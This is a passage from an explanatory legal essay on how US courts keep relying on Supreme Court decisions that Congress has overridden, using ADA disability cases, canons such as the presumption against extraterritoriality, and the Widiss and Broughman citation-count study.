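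This kind of error is hard to find by checking *Sutton*, because a later judge may cite only the circuit's own decision. Widiss compares the superseded Supreme Court decisions to roots that supported many lower-court rulings, including rulings on whether particular conditions count as disabilities. Congress overrode the Supreme Court decisions, but courts still have to reconsider the lower-court rulings one by one.

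Lawyers are probably responsible for many of the mistakes. The National Council on Disability's *A Promising Start* (2013) found significant improvement in the early decisions under the Act, but also criticised "substandard, sometimes dismal" pleadings and briefs for plaintiffs. A survey by Barry, East and Karin, cited by Widiss, found that 62.5 per cent of early complaints that did not ask for an accommodation left out a "regarded as" claim, although it was usually the easiest to prove. Defence lawyers made mistakes too. In *Aldini v. Kroger* (2014), a judge in Michigan criticised the company because all its arguments depended directly on standards Congress had rejected. That judge corrected the error, but a busier or less experienced one might have copied it into the opinion.

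Widiss did not review the briefs in her cases, so she can't say whether the lawyers or the judge made the mistake first in each. Even if the lawyers did, a judge has to apply the current statute, especially when the plaintiff has no lawyer. Federal courts received about 5,000 ADA cases in 2013 alone, so most of these judges had probably seen the new definition before.

### Have the errors faded?

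Courts cited the two decisions much less by 2012. Citations of *Sutton* fell from 286 in 2008 to 131 in 2012, and citations of *Toyota* fell from 303 to 122. Citations that Shepard's classed as positive fell by a larger percentage, from 91 to 22 for *Sutton* and from 76 to 11 for *Toyota*. Widiss says this decline looks more like what follows an overruling than what follows a typical override, and thinks it may be because Congress named the decisions in the statute.

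Porter's findings are less encouraging. In an earlier study of decisions through 2013, she had found only a handful that she thought wrong. For her 2019 article, she read every decision she could find from 2014 to 2018 on the definition of disability. She judged that 210 of the 976 decisions, more than a fifth, had wrongly held that the plaintiff was not disabled.

Not all of those 210 are shadow precedents. Porter includes cases in which plaintiffs failed to describe their conditions properly, along with cases in which courts seemed unaware of the Act or used the wrong law for "regarded as" claims. She relied on her own reading of what the Act requires, and she counts some courts as wrong for insisting on a long-term impairment, a point Widiss considers arguable. Her two studies also don't prove that courts got worse after 2013, because Widiss found many errors in decisions from that year.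 The earlier study covered cases decided under the amendments, and a search for such cases could easily miss an opinion that never mentions them.

Porter also suspects some judges of hostility to disability claims, though she admits that hostility is hard to distinguish from honest error. Before 2008, many scholars had described a judicial "backlash" against the ADA. Hostility could explain why a judge reads the new definition grudgingly, but it less naturally explains an opinion like *Morgan v. Goodwill*, in which the judge quoted the new rule in full just before contradicting it.

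Courts now use the old tests much less often, but they have not stopped entirely. The more recent evidence does not include counts. The Great Lakes ADA Center, in a brief written nearly a decade after the Act, reported that courts were "uniformly acknowledging" the broader definition. This is compatible with Porter's findings, since a court can acknowledge the definition and then misapply it. Anderson (2022) treated reliance on older precedent, and on the old "regarded as" test, as continuing problems. Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2024) reported that in September 2024 the Third Circuit had to rule that *Macfarlan v. Ivy Hill*, one of its own decisions applying the old standard to events before the amendments, does not control later claims. A 2025 casebook supplement from Carolina Academic Press says that some courts still use a narrow definition that "seems to disregard" the Act.

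### What a citator shows

Before citing a decision, American lawyers check it in a citator, a research service that warns when a decision may no longer be good law. The two main citators, Shepard's and Westlaw's KeyCite, have relied almost entirely on later court opinions. They add a warning almost at once when the Supreme Court overrules a decision, but generally add one only after a court has said so in an opinion when Congress overrides it.

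In 2014 Widiss found that this took about four years on average on Westlaw, though the median for restorative overrides like the 2008 Act was only about four months. A red flag, Westlaw's strongest warning, can take even longer. *Communication Breakdown* explains that Westlaw's rules give a Supreme Court decision a red flag only if the Court itself says the decision is superseded or the statute names it, and Widiss found that Westlaw did not always follow the second rule. Only about a fifth of overridden Supreme Court decisions had a red flag, and this was still true when she checked again in 2019.

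Late flags do not explain most of the errors about *Sutton* itself. Shepard's classed 31 of the 2009 citations of *Sutton* as warnings, so a lawyer who checked the decision in 2013 should have noticed a problem. But a general warning did not show which parts of *Sutton* had survived, and a lawyer who cited only a circuit decision such as *Baker* might have seen no warning.

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, now offers features aimed at both problems. According to its *What is a citator?*, a red-striped flag marks a decision that is no longer good law on at least one identified point. Its *Westlaw Edge* advertises a warning for decisions that rely on an "overruled or otherwise invalid prior decision". That could catch a ruling that depends on *Sutton* if the service treats decisions superseded by Congress as invalid, but the wording leaves this unclear. These are the seller's own descriptions,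 not evidence that the flags work for overrides. An AI research tool that drafts from earlier opinions without checking the current statute may also copy the old test from *Baker*, along with the statement that Congress superseded *Sutton* only "on other grounds".

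## General rules of interpretation that outlive the decisions announcing them

Everything that Congress rejected in *Sutton* and *Toyota* concerned one statutory definition. Courts also decide cases using general rules for reading statutes, called canons of construction, and overrides rarely mention them. A canon that helped produce an overridden decision can therefore reappear decades later in a dispute about an unrelated law.

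### Canons and rationales

Widiss defines "rationale" as only the reasoning about "the specific statutory language in question", which excludes canons of interpretation. She borrows the distinction from the legal scholar Earl Maltz, who separates the conventions a court could apply in any case from its reasons for a particular rule.

Suppose the judge who acquitted the cyclist in the park had given two reasons: that a vehicle must have an engine, and that courts should read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused, a canon known as the rule of lenity. After the council adds bicycles to the ordinance, a judge hearing the case of the horse and cart has good reason to doubt the engine test. But hardly anyone would say the council had abolished the rule of lenity, and a judge trying someone under the city's fireworks ordinance should still apply it.

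Widiss proposes a presumption that an override supersedes the court's reading of the statute. Leaving canons out of this presumption makes sense and keeps it manageable. Otherwise, a sentence about bicycles would unsettle the reading of every ordinance in the city. In three lines of Supreme Court cases, however, it is much harder to tell which reasons belong to the canon and which to the particular statute.

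### Statutes that stop at the border

Boureslan, an American citizen born in Lebanon, took a job in Houston in 1979 with a subsidiary of the Arabian American Oil Company. A year later he moved to Saudi Arabia to work for the parent company, which dismissed him in 1984. He sued under Title VII for discrimination by race, religion and national origin. In March 1991 the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.*, usually called *Aramco*, that Title VII did not protect Americans working abroad.

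Chief Justice William Rehnquist relied on a presumption that Congress legislates only for the United States unless it shows that it intends otherwise. The presumption came from *Foley Bros. v. Filardo* (1949), and the Court had barely applied it in the four decades since. Boureslan had a decent textual argument against applying it to Title VII. The statute exempts employers "with respect to the employment of aliens outside any State", and Congress would hardly have needed to exempt foreigners working abroad if the statute covered nobody there. Rehnquist answered that on this reading Title VII would also bind a French company that employed an American in France. He added that if merely plausible readings could displace the presumption, "there would be little left" of it.

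Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, accepted the presumption but thought the majority had made it far too strong. He thought a court should use it only after exhausting the other evidence of Congress's intent. Rehnquist had converted it into a "clear statement" rule, which lets a court ignore that evidence unless Congress has stated the point explicitly.

The EEOC had also argued that Title VII applied abroad. Rehnquist used the standard from *Gilbert* to decide how much weight the agency's opinion deserved, thirteen years after Congress had overridden that decision. Justice Antonin Scalia refused to join this part of the opinion because the Court had since adopted a more deferential approach to agencies. Neither justice mentioned the override. It is hard to fault them for that, because the standard had nothing to do with pregnancy, the subject of the override.

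Rehnquist found further support in the age discrimination statute. Several lower courts had held that it did not apply overseas, and in 1984 Congress had amended it to cover Americans working abroad for American companies. He took this as proof that Congress knew how to extend a statute overseas when it wanted to. He wrote that Congress could do the same for Title VII and "calibrate its provisions in a way that we cannot".

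Congress accepted the invitation within eight months. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 extended Title VII to American citizens working abroad for American employers, except where compliance would break the foreign country's law. The wording closely follows the 1984 amendment.

Nineteen years later, the presumption determined the outcome of a securities case. National Australia Bank's share price had fallen after it wrote down its Florida mortgage business by $2.2 billion. Australians who had bought the shares outside the United States sued in New York, alleging that executives in Florida had manipulated the business's figures. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 bans deception in connection with buying or selling securities, but its text does not specify whether the ban applies abroad. For about four decades, appeals courts had asked whether enough of the fraudulent conduct or its effects had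 occurred in the United States.

Scalia discarded that approach in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morrison v. National Australia Bank Ltd.* (2010). Writing for five Justices, he held that the ban covers only purchases or sales of securities listed on American exchanges, and purchases or sales of other securities made in the United States. All eight Justices who took part ruled against the Australians, but three did not fully share his reasoning.

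Scalia relied on *Aramco* for a strict version of the presumption, though he could have taken the basic presumption from the 1949 decision, which Congress had never overridden. He cited *Aramco* for the rules that a general reference to foreign commerce does not extend a statute abroad and that a merely possible reading cannot overcome the presumption. He also used it to decide when a dispute with some American facts still counts as foreign. Boureslan was an American hired in Houston, yet the Court had ruled against him because, as Scalia put it, the "focus" of Title VII was domestic employment. Scalia reasoned that the Exchange Act likewise focused on where people buy and sell securities, so it did not matter that the alleged deception began in Florida.

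But the claim that Title VII focuses on domestic employment is a conclusion about Title VII, and Congress extended the statute to foreign workplaces in the same year the Court reached that conclusion. It is fair to say that, for the Exchange Act, Scalia borrowed only the question about a statute's focus and not the answer. Still, his main illustration of how to use the question was an answer that Congress had already overridden.

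Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, objected. He had dissented with Marshall in 1991, and he now called *Aramco* "surely the most extreme application" of the presumption in his time on the Court. In a footnote he added that it was "one of the most short lived", because Congress had repudiated it in the 1991 Act. Under the new rule, he wrote, if New York executives went door to door in Manhattan and tricked a retiree into putting her savings into a company listed only overseas, she could not sue them under the Exchange Act's ban.

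Scalia replied in a footnote of his own. In his view, the 1991 amendment showed only that Congress can explicitly extend a law overseas, and limit the extension, when it chooses. Rehnquist had made nearly the same argument from the 1984 amendment. Both times, the Supreme Court treated Congress's extension of one employment statute abroad as a reason to confine another statute to the United States. The majority in *Gross* drew a similar inference between two statutes with shared wording, but Scalia drew it between an employment law and a securities law that have almost nothing in common.

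Congress partly overrode *Morrison* as well. Within a month, it adopted a version of the old conduct-and-effects approach in the Dodd-Frank Act for fraud cases brought by the government, but not by private investors. *Morrison*'s method of interpretation also survived the override. In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), all seven participating Justices joined the part of the opinion that set out a two-step test built on *Morrison*.

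### Expert witnesses and "attorney's fees"

In American lawsuits each side normally pays its own lawyers, but many civil rights statutes let the winner recover a reasonable attorney's fee. In *West Virginia University Hospitals v. Casey* (1991), a hospital had won a case against Pennsylvania officials over payments for treating poor patients, and it also wanted to recover what it had paid its expert witnesses. Scalia, writing for a majority of six, surveyed the federal statutes and found that Congress had often listed attorney's fees and expert fees separately. He concluded that "attorney's fee" does not include expert fees.

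The 1991 Act changed this for suits under Title VII and section 1981, where courts can now add expert fees. It did not change section 1983, which people use to sue state officials and which the hospital had used, so the hospital would have lost again. Christiansen and Eskridge still describe *Casey* as overridden, which fits their definition, since it includes statutes that leave the original result alone but change the result in later cases.

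In *Arlington Central School District v. Murphy* (2006), parents had won a dispute with a New York school district over their disabled child's education. The special education statute let them recover "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of the costs," and they also sought their educational consultant's fees. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, relied partly on *Casey* in holding that the phrase does not cover experts. He also reasoned that states are entitled to clear notice of the conditions attached to federal money. Justice Stephen Breyer, one of three dissenters, pointed to a 1986 conference report in which negotiators from both houses of Congress had written that the phrase included expert fees.

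Comparing wording across all federal statutes is a general method, but Alito mostly took from *Casey* the result of that method, a settled meaning for "attorney's fees". Under Widiss's definition, that is rationale, so *Murphy* resembles *Smith v. City of Jackson*, where the Court applied *Wards Cove* to the age statute after Congress had overridden it for Title VII. Alito had a better excuse than the *Smith* Court, because Congress had left *Casey*'s rule in place for section 1983 suits, including the kind the hospital had brought.

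### Tobacco, power plants and tariffs

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to regulate cigarettes, reasoning that nicotine is a drug and cigarettes are devices for delivering it. The Supreme Court rejected the claim five to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that the agency would have had to ban cigarettes as unsafe, although Congress had passed several laws that assumed they would stay on sale. She added that Congress was unlikely to have given the agency a decision of such "economic and political significance" in obscure language.

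The Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the FDA detailed powers over tobacco but did not let it ban cigarettes altogether. Christiansen and Eskridge list the Act among restorative overrides, but that classification is open to question. Congress gave tobacco products their own chapter of the statute, with separate standards, rather than simply declaring that cigarettes had been drug-delivery devices all along. One can read this as agreement with O'Connor that the old drug law did not suit tobacco.

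O'Connor's remark about significance became one of the foundations of what the Court now calls the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political importance to point to clear authorisation from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court applied the doctrine by six votes to three. It stopped the Environmental Protection Agency from using its authority to determine the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants to force a nationwide move away from coal. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, objected that the Court in *Brown & Williamson* had read a statute in context in the ordinary way, and that the majority was inventing a special rule.

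If Kagan is right about the older case, it makes canons harder to separate from rationales. In 2000 the remark was one of several reasons for reading the drug statute as O'Connor did, so Widiss's definition would count it as part of the rationale. The Court only later restated it as a rule for all statutes, and by 2022 Congress had long since superseded the decision. A judge who wanted to keep the engine test in the park could similarly announce a canon that ordinances about public places cover only motorised things unless the council clearly says otherwise. An exception for canons is of little use if a court can turn an overridden reason into a canon by stating it more broadly.

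The major questions doctrine came up again in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Donald Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency statute that lets the President "regulate" importation, and the Court held by six votes to three that the statute does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts saw the tariffs' "economic and political significance" as a reason to hesitate. He quoted that phrase from *Brown & Williamson*, through *West Virginia*, without mentioning that Congress had superseded the tobacco decision. The government expected the tariffs to cut the national deficit by $4 trillion, which Roberts noted dwarfed the $430 billion at stake when the Court applied the doctrine to student loans in 2023.

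Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Kagan, with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough to show it. The part that all six joined relies on those tools. The statute lists nine powers without mentioning tariffs or duties, and the government could not name any other law in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's principal dissent proposed an exception to the doctrine for foreign affairs, which Roberts rejected. The tariff case therefore continues the reasoning of *Brown & Williamson*, but only in a passage that three Justices supported and that the majority did not need to reach its result.

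### Whether an override counts against a method

The main argument for letting canons survive an override is that legislators can reject one decision without having a view on other laws. Members of Congress who voted in 1991 to protect Americans working in Saudi Arabia did not need an opinion on how courts should read a securities law from 1934. Scalia argued in *Morrison* that a canon provides "a stable background against which Congress can legislate with predictable effects". If an override weakened a canon everywhere, it could change the meaning of laws that nobody was debating, including laws whose drafters had relied on the canon.

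Some canons are even meant to prompt Congress to respond. Christiansen and Eskridge call them "override-inviting" and give the rule of lenity as an example. On this view, *Aramco* was a success because the Court left the question to Congress, and Congress's answer included an exception for foreign law that judges could not easily have written.

The opposing argument is that judges should trust a canon a little less when Congress promptly overrides a decision that relied on it. In *Aramco*, Rehnquist quoted the 1949 decision's description of the presumption as a way of finding "unexpressed congressional intent". That makes the presumption an estimate of what Congress wants, and with the override Congress said the estimate was wrong. A single override is weak evidence against the method, though, since the Congress of 1991 may have wanted something that the Congress of 1964 did not.

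A long series of overrides would be better evidence, and Stevens cited one in his *Casey* dissent. He attacked the majority's "purely literal approach" by listing recent decisions of the same kind that Congress had overridden, including *Gilbert*. Christiansen and Eskridge later found some support for him in their study of 275 overridden decisions. Congress was significantly more likely to override the Court when it had relied on a text's plain meaning, especially when it had drawn comparisons across the whole code, as in *Casey*. Overrides were also more likely when the Court had rejected a federal agency's interpretation, as in *Gilbert*, *Aramco* and *Brown & Williamson*. Christiansen and Eskridge present these findings only as correlations.

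How much an override should count against a canon depends on what the canon is for. Marshall pointed out in *Aramco* that clear-statement rules do less to reveal what Congress intended than "to shield important values". Such a rule doesn't predict what Congress intended, so overrides can't prove it wrong. But a court that adopts one should admit that it is protecting a value and stop describing the rule as a guide to intent. Roberts defends the major questions doctrine on both grounds, citing the separation of powers and "a practical understanding of legislative intent". The Tobacco Control Act could at most weaken the argument from intent.

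On balance, a canon should outlive an overridden decision, but courts should not use that decision to settle how strong the canon is. Scalia was entitled to rely on the presumption, which he could trace to 1949. But he needed more than a footnote to defend *Aramco*'s strict version of it, because the Court in that case had set aside evidence of intent that the dissenters found sufficient, and Congress had then adopted the result the dissenters wanted.

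Congress can also reject a method of interpretation openly. Christiansen and Eskridge suggest that it amend the Dictionary Act, which defines terms for federal statutes generally, to stop courts from drawing some inferences from differences in wording between statutes. Congress took a narrower step in 2007, when it amended the law on access to government records so that courts would not apply a presumption about legal fees that the Supreme Court had applied to other statutes in 2001. But a clause like that covers only the law that contains it. A court that reasons as Scalia did in his footnote could cite the clause as proof that Congress knows how to displace the presumption when it wants to.

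## What citation counts show across 166 overridden decisions

Scholars picked most of the overrides described so far because courts had disagreed about them or had plainly misapplied them. Cases chosen that way show how overridden reasoning survives, but not whether *Gilbert* and *Lorance* are typical of overridden decisions or among the worst. Widiss and Broughman tried to find out by counting citations of 166 Supreme Court decisions that Congress had overridden. On average, courts cited these decisions almost as much after the override as before it. When the Supreme Court overruled a decision, citations fell much further.

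### Three groups of decisions

*Communication Breakdown* compares the 166 overridden decisions with 55 that the Supreme Court overruled. The overrides and overrulings all took place between 1985 and 2011. Widiss and Broughman used Shepard's, the Lexis citator, to collect citations to each decision from five years before it was overridden or overruled to ten years after.

Comparing citation counts before and after an override is not enough to show its effect, because courts cite most decisions less as they age. Newer decisions on the same point replace them, and some kinds of dispute stop arising. If citations of a decision fall by a tenth after it is overridden, the override may not be the cause.

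Widiss and Broughman therefore added 141 control decisions that neither Congress nor the Court had repudiated, and matched them to the repudiated decisions by subject, year of decision and other characteristics. A control decision has no repudiation date to separate the years before from the years after, so that date has to come from the decision it is matched with.

Economists call this design difference-in-differences. The researcher takes the change in citations of the overridden decisions and subtracts the change for the controls over the same period. The result is a good estimate of the overrides' effect only if citations of both groups would have changed by the same amount without the overrides.

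### The shadow-precedent score

When Congress or the Court rejects a decision, one would expect other courts to rely on it less and warn about it more. Widiss and Broughman measure both changes with net citations, which are the citations that Shepard's classes as positive or neutral minus those it classes as warnings or otherwise negative, such as a remark that a statute has superseded the decision. A decision's shadow-precedent score is its average yearly net citations after the event divided by the average before it. A score of 1 means no change, and 0.5 means that net citations have halved.

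Widiss and Broughman left out the year of the event and the two years after it because an override, unlike an overruling, usually applies only to later conduct. The general results held when they left out more or fewer years.

Suppose that before an override, courts cited a decision 44 times a year, with 42 citations positive or neutral and two negative. Subtracting the negative citations from the others leaves 40 net citations. From the third year after the override to the tenth, courts cite the decision 46 times a year, with 41 citations positive or neutral and five negative, leaving 36 net citations. The score is 36 divided by 40, or 0.90, even though courts mention the decision slightly more often than before. Over the same years, net citations of the matched control decision fall from 50 to 48, a score of 0.96. The control's four-point fall is ordinary ageing, so the estimated effect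 of the override is the difference between the two scores, a fall of six percentage points.

The table gives the average scores in the study. The last column subtracts the control group's score from each of the others.

| Group | Decisions | Average score | Difference from controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overruled by the Supreme Court | 55 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| Overridden by Congress | 166 | 0.89 | −0.08 |
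| Overridden, restorative | part of the 166 | 0.70 | −0.27 |
| Overridden, updating or clarifying | part of the 166 | 0.94 | −0.03 |
| Control | 141 | 0.97 | |

By this measure, an average override had about a fifth of the effect of an average overruling. Restorative overrides, in which Congress denounces the court's reading as wrong, had an effect much closer to that of overrulings. Updating and clarifying overrides made almost no difference to citations. If the overridden group contains only these kinds, the averages imply that only about a fifth were restorative. The 0.89 figure would then mostly reflect updating and clarifying overrides, which few people outside the field would have noticed.

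The score of 0.58 for overruled decisions is also surprisingly high. Most of the remaining citations must concern parts of those decisions that the Supreme Court left alone, since lower courts are surely not defying it on that scale. A correction that courts fully obey should therefore score nearer to 0.58 than to zero, and an override that scored 0.58 would be working about as well as an overruling.

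*Communication Breakdown* also charts the medians, which show the same pattern as the averages. Net citations of overruled decisions drop quickly, while those of overridden decisions decline about as gradually as those of the controls. The medians are a useful check because a few odd decisions cannot distort them, whereas an average of ratios can mislead when some of the decisions are obscure. A decision whose net citations rise from two a year to four scores 2.0, and it counts as much in the average as a famous decision whose citations fall from 200 to 100.

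### Deep and shallow corrections

Widiss and Broughman rated each overruling and override for depth (how completely it rejected the earlier opinion) and explicitness (how openly the Court or Congress expressed its disapproval). Deeper and more explicit rejections led to larger declines in citations in both groups. But citations fell more after an overruling than after an override at every level of depth, and at every level of explicitness. The larger effect of overrulings therefore doesn't seem to arise only because the Court may reject a whole decision while Congress changes one part of it.

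This answer to the objection is only as good as the ratings, and courts often disagree about how deep an override is. The 1978 amendment is shallow if Congress made an exception for pregnancy and deep if it rejected *Gilbert*'s whole test of discrimination. The Supreme Court read it as deep in 1983, and the judge in *Martinez* in effect read it as shallow sixteen years later. Anyone who rates such an override has to take a side. An overruling is easier to rate because the Court usually explains how much of the old decision it is rejecting.

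### Which parts of a decision courts stop citing

Courts may also be citing overridden decisions for points that Congress didn't change, as they properly do when they cite *Price Waterhouse* on sexual stereotypes. To check this, Widiss and Broughman examined a random sample of 60 overridden and 20 overruled decisions. Lexis prints headnotes above each opinion, each summarising one legal point, and Shepard's records which headnote a later citation concerns. Researchers can therefore count citations to a single point instead of the whole opinion.

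They sorted the headnotes by hand into three categories. Some state a proposition that the later statute or decision directly superseded. Others state reasoning connected with that proposition, and the rest have nothing to do with it. In the park example, the headnotes to the cyclist's acquittal might read:

1. A person may ride a bicycle in the park.
2. A vehicle must have an engine.
3. A defendant has 30 days to appeal.

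When the council adds bicycles to the ordinance, it directly supersedes the first headnote and leaves the third untouched. The second is connected reasoning, the kind of proposition Widiss's 2009 argument was about, because a judge who still follows it will let the horse and cart through.

After Congress or the Court rejected a proposition, other courts cited it much less, but their citations of the reasoning connected to it changed about as much as their citations of unrelated parts of the opinion. Widiss and Broughman's statistical model compared the change in citations of each group of headnotes with the change for unrelated headnotes. The coefficient was −0.745 for directly superseded propositions. For connected reasoning it was only −0.138, which is small enough to be chance.

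The fall of 0.745 means that the overall score of 0.89 overstates how often courts cite what Congress rejected. *Communication Breakdown* also reports that the fall was much larger after overrulings than after overrides, so the gap between the two remains even at the level of single propositions.

The result for connected reasoning pools the overridden decisions with the overruled ones, so it isn't statistical proof of what happened with *Gilbert* and *Lorance*. Reasoning connected with a rejected proposition may survive an overruling as easily as an override, in which case courts treat Congress no worse in this respect than they treat the Supreme Court. Only 20 of the 80 decisions were overruled, which is few for estimating the two groups separately. The pooled result also doesn't prove that connected reasoning is unaffected, because the coefficient is negative and a study with more decisions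 might detect a modest decline.

Some connected reasoning should survive an override. If the old court gave two reasons for its reading of a statute, and Congress's new words contradict only one, a judge can properly keep using the other. A researcher counting headnotes cannot tell that judge from the one in *Martinez*.

### How far to trust the comparison with overrulings

Congress can override only decisions that interpret statutes, but the 55 decisions that the Supreme Court overruled include some that interpret the Constitution. Constitutional overrulings are often national news, so judges and lawyers are likely to know about them. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), for example, the Court overruled its own 1986 decision and held that states could not make gay sex a crime. Part of the gap between 0.58 and 0.89 may come from the prominence of the cases rather than from whether Congress or the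 Court made the correction. It would be fairer to compare overrides only with overrulings of statutory decisions, but the Court rarely overrules those, so there would be few to count.

Congress and the Court also don't choose at random which decisions to reject. *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions* (Uribe, Spriggs and Hansford, 2014) sets out to show that Congress is more likely to override a decision the further it is, ideologically, from the legislators whose votes are pivotal. Widiss lists other factors that earlier studies found to make a congressional response more likely, including strong interest from organised groups, a loss for the federal government and a divided vote on the Court. A decision like that may concern a dispute that is still active. If Congress had done nothing, courts might then have cited it more and more,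 while citations of a less contentious control decision declined. In that case, the override had a larger effect than 0.08.

The bias may run the other way for overruled decisions. The Court has said that it may overrule a reading of a statute once later developments have "removed or weakened the conceptual underpinnings" of the decision. Lower courts may already have been abandoning such a decision before the Court overruled it. Since the baseline is an average over the five years before the event, some of the fall to 0.58 would then have happened anyway. Both biases would understate the effect of overrides relative to overrulings. Still, they would have to be large to explain the difference between 0.58 and 0.89, and they do not explain why the difference persists among decisions on which Congress and the Court were equally explicit.

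Net citations count a neutral mention as though the judge had relied on the decision, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know how often courts go wrong. A judge who recounts the history of the disability statute, for example, will probably mention *Sutton*. Neutral citations inflate the scores of all three groups, so comparing the groups cancels much of the effect. Some of it remains if judges discuss overridden decisions as background more often than overruled ones. That is plausible, because a judge explaining an amendment usually has to explain what it amended.

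The counts show that courts still cite the overridden decisions and seldom add a warning. They don't establish the stronger claim in *Communication Breakdown* that ten years after an override, most overridden decisions are "still widely cited as controlling precedent". Widiss supports that claim with the disability cases. Courts made frequent mistakes in those cases even though the 2008 Act was unusually direct and well publicised, so she infers that mistakes probably make up a large share of citations after more obscure overrides. This is a reasonable guess, but she never claimed that the disability opinions she read were typical, and obscure overrides tend to be the updating kind, which often leave much of the old decision correct.

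*Sutton* illustrates how loosely citations and errors are connected. Some judges kept applying the test that Congress had rejected, even though yearly citations to the case fell by more than half between 2008 and 2012, a drop that would make the override look like a success in a table of scores.

The citation data end in 2013, so only decisions that Congress or the Court rejected by 2003 have the full ten years of later citations. A decision overridden in 2008 has five, and only three after the study drops the excluded years. The data also predate the newer citator warnings. *Communication Breakdown* restated the findings in 2020 without extending the counts, and there seems to be no published replication. A replication would be useful because if slow or missing warnings caused much of the problem, scores should have dropped after the services improved their warnings.

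### Ignorance, unclear statutes or resistance

In 2009 Widiss offered two explanations for why judges keep relying on overridden decisions. They may be trying to follow Congress but misreading what it wants. Or they may prefer the old policy, deliberately read the override narrowly, and cite the old decision as cover. The 2017 study mostly supports the first explanation. Widiss and Broughman write that the pattern suggests "information failure or ambiguity" drives the continued citations more than ideological disagreement does.

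The study's main evidence is that scores were higher after updating or clarifying overrides than after restorative ones, in which Congress tells judges they were wrong. If judges were resisting Congress, scores should be highest after restorative overrides. Judges have little ideological reason to resist updating or clarifying overrides, which they have often asked for. But they may easily miss them, because the new rule may be deep inside a long reform bill and citators tend to flag such overrides late.

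Widiss and Broughman also tested ideology and found no sign that it was the main cause. If it were, we would expect conservative judges to keep citing overridden decisions with conservative results while liberal judges stopped, and the reverse for decisions with liberal results. They admit that their measure of ideology was crude. A crude measure tends to hide a real relationship, so this result is weak evidence that none exists.

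Scores might also be higher after updating overrides because judges can often still properly cite the decision for its reading of any words that Congress kept. Part of the difference between 0.94 and 0.70 may therefore reflect correct citations rather than ignorance. Widiss and Broughman controlled for depth, a rating of how much Congress rejected, when they compared overrides with overrulings, but that rating doesn't necessarily measure how much of the old reasoning remained sound.

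A more serious difficulty is that judges can resist an override effectively without citing the overridden decision, by citing the new statute and reading it narrowly. In the *Union Pacific* case, Judge Gruender made a comparison much like the one in *Gilbert* without relying on *Gilbert* as authority. In *Gross*, the Supreme Court set aside both the override and *Price Waterhouse*, which gave lower courts less reason to cite *Price Waterhouse* in age cases. If citations fell as a result, the decision's score fell too, and the study would count the drop as a sign that the 1991 override was working.

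"Information failure" and "ambiguity" also need different remedies. Better warnings would help a judge who has never heard of the amendment, but not one who has read it carefully and cannot tell whether Congress rejected the old reasoning. Widiss and Broughman's summary joins the two explanations, but the headnote results help separate them. A judge who doesn't know about an override should be as likely to cite the superseded proposition as the reasoning connected to it, yet citations of superseded propositions fell sharply while citations of connected reasoning hardly changed. That pattern fits better with judges knowing what Congress or the Court rejected but being unsure how far the rejection extends. This inference is also weakened by the pooling of overrides with overrulings, and because citations fell less after overrides, some judges may simply not have known about them.

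### Disagreement after 100 overrides

Jeb Barnes had approached the question differently thirteen years earlier. In *Overruled?* (2004), he asked whether an override makes judges agree more, or whether independent judges find ways around it. He began with formalism, an older view of law on which a clearer rule should produce more consistent decisions almost automatically. If the speed limit is 35 miles per hour and a driver exceeds it, the judge imposes the fine. But the same rule covers an ambulance driver on the way to an emergency room, and the judge cannot tell from the text alone whether to fine him.

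Many political scientists draw a stronger conclusion from this. Known as behaviouralists, they explain judges' votes mainly by the judges' political preferences. They would expect most overrides to be symbolic, because judges can bend almost any wording. They would attribute any agreement among judges after an override to shared preferences.

Barnes's results partly support both views. Substantial disagreement remained after 49 of the 100 overrides he studied, but after only about a third of those in which Congress had tried to settle the question itself. So clear drafting helped, but it did not guarantee agreement.

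Judging from these figures how much the overrides helped requires knowing how divided the courts were before. Congress often steps in because appeals courts have split. If the courts had been divided on all 100 questions, agreement on 51 of them would be a considerable achievement. Agreement also does not show that courts followed the override, because under the definition Widiss reports, judges who all overlooked it and kept applying the old rule would count as agreeing.

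Citation counts, like votes, also don't reveal a judge's motives. Barnes notes an objection from legal scholars who think that law influences judges through their sense of professional duty. These scholars argue that judges may disagree in good faith about a hard question, and that like-minded judges may agree because they are all pursuing the same policy.

Still, Barnes found that the more judges had divided along partisan lines before an override, the more likely they were to keep disagreeing after it, even when Congress had tried to settle the question. The 2017 averages do not show this pattern, but it fits the contrast he found between tax and civil rights. Widiss acknowledged in 2009 that it gives some support to the suspicion that judges wilfully disregard Congress, but noted that it does not explain how they justify doing so in legal terms.

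The two studies can be reconciled. Widiss and Broughman averaged over every kind of override, and most overrides do not concern questions that divide judges politically. For those, it is enough to explain the continued citations that judges don't know about the amendment or aren't sure how far it reaches. Barnes's finding about partisanship concerns the minority of overrides on which judges hold strong views. Averages for all 166 decisions could easily hide a strong effect of ideology in a field like civil rights.

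Counting citations is not enough to settle the matter. Barnes describes the test that behaviouralists would want, in which a researcher predicts from the words of the override how each later case should come out, checks whether judges decided it that way, and then looks at whether the judges' politics explain the departures. That would take a great deal of reading, and in the hard cases researchers would disagree about the prediction for the same reasons that judges disagree about the result.

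Until somebody does that work, there is a good case that information failure explains why courts keep following precedents after an ordinary override, but a poor case that it explains the best-known disputes about discrimination. It cannot explain the Supreme Court's own decisions, because every Justice in *Ledbetter* and *Gross* knew what Congress had done. Justice Alito discussed the 1991 amendment in a footnote in *Ledbetter*, and Justice Thomas based his argument in *Gross* on it.

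## What courts should do with an overridden decision

The Justices in *Ledbetter* and *Gross* disagreed about how much of the old reasoning Congress had overridden along with the old results, and they had no settled rule for deciding. Widiss proposed one in 2009. The main worry is that judges who followed it might go further than Congress did.

### Two rules

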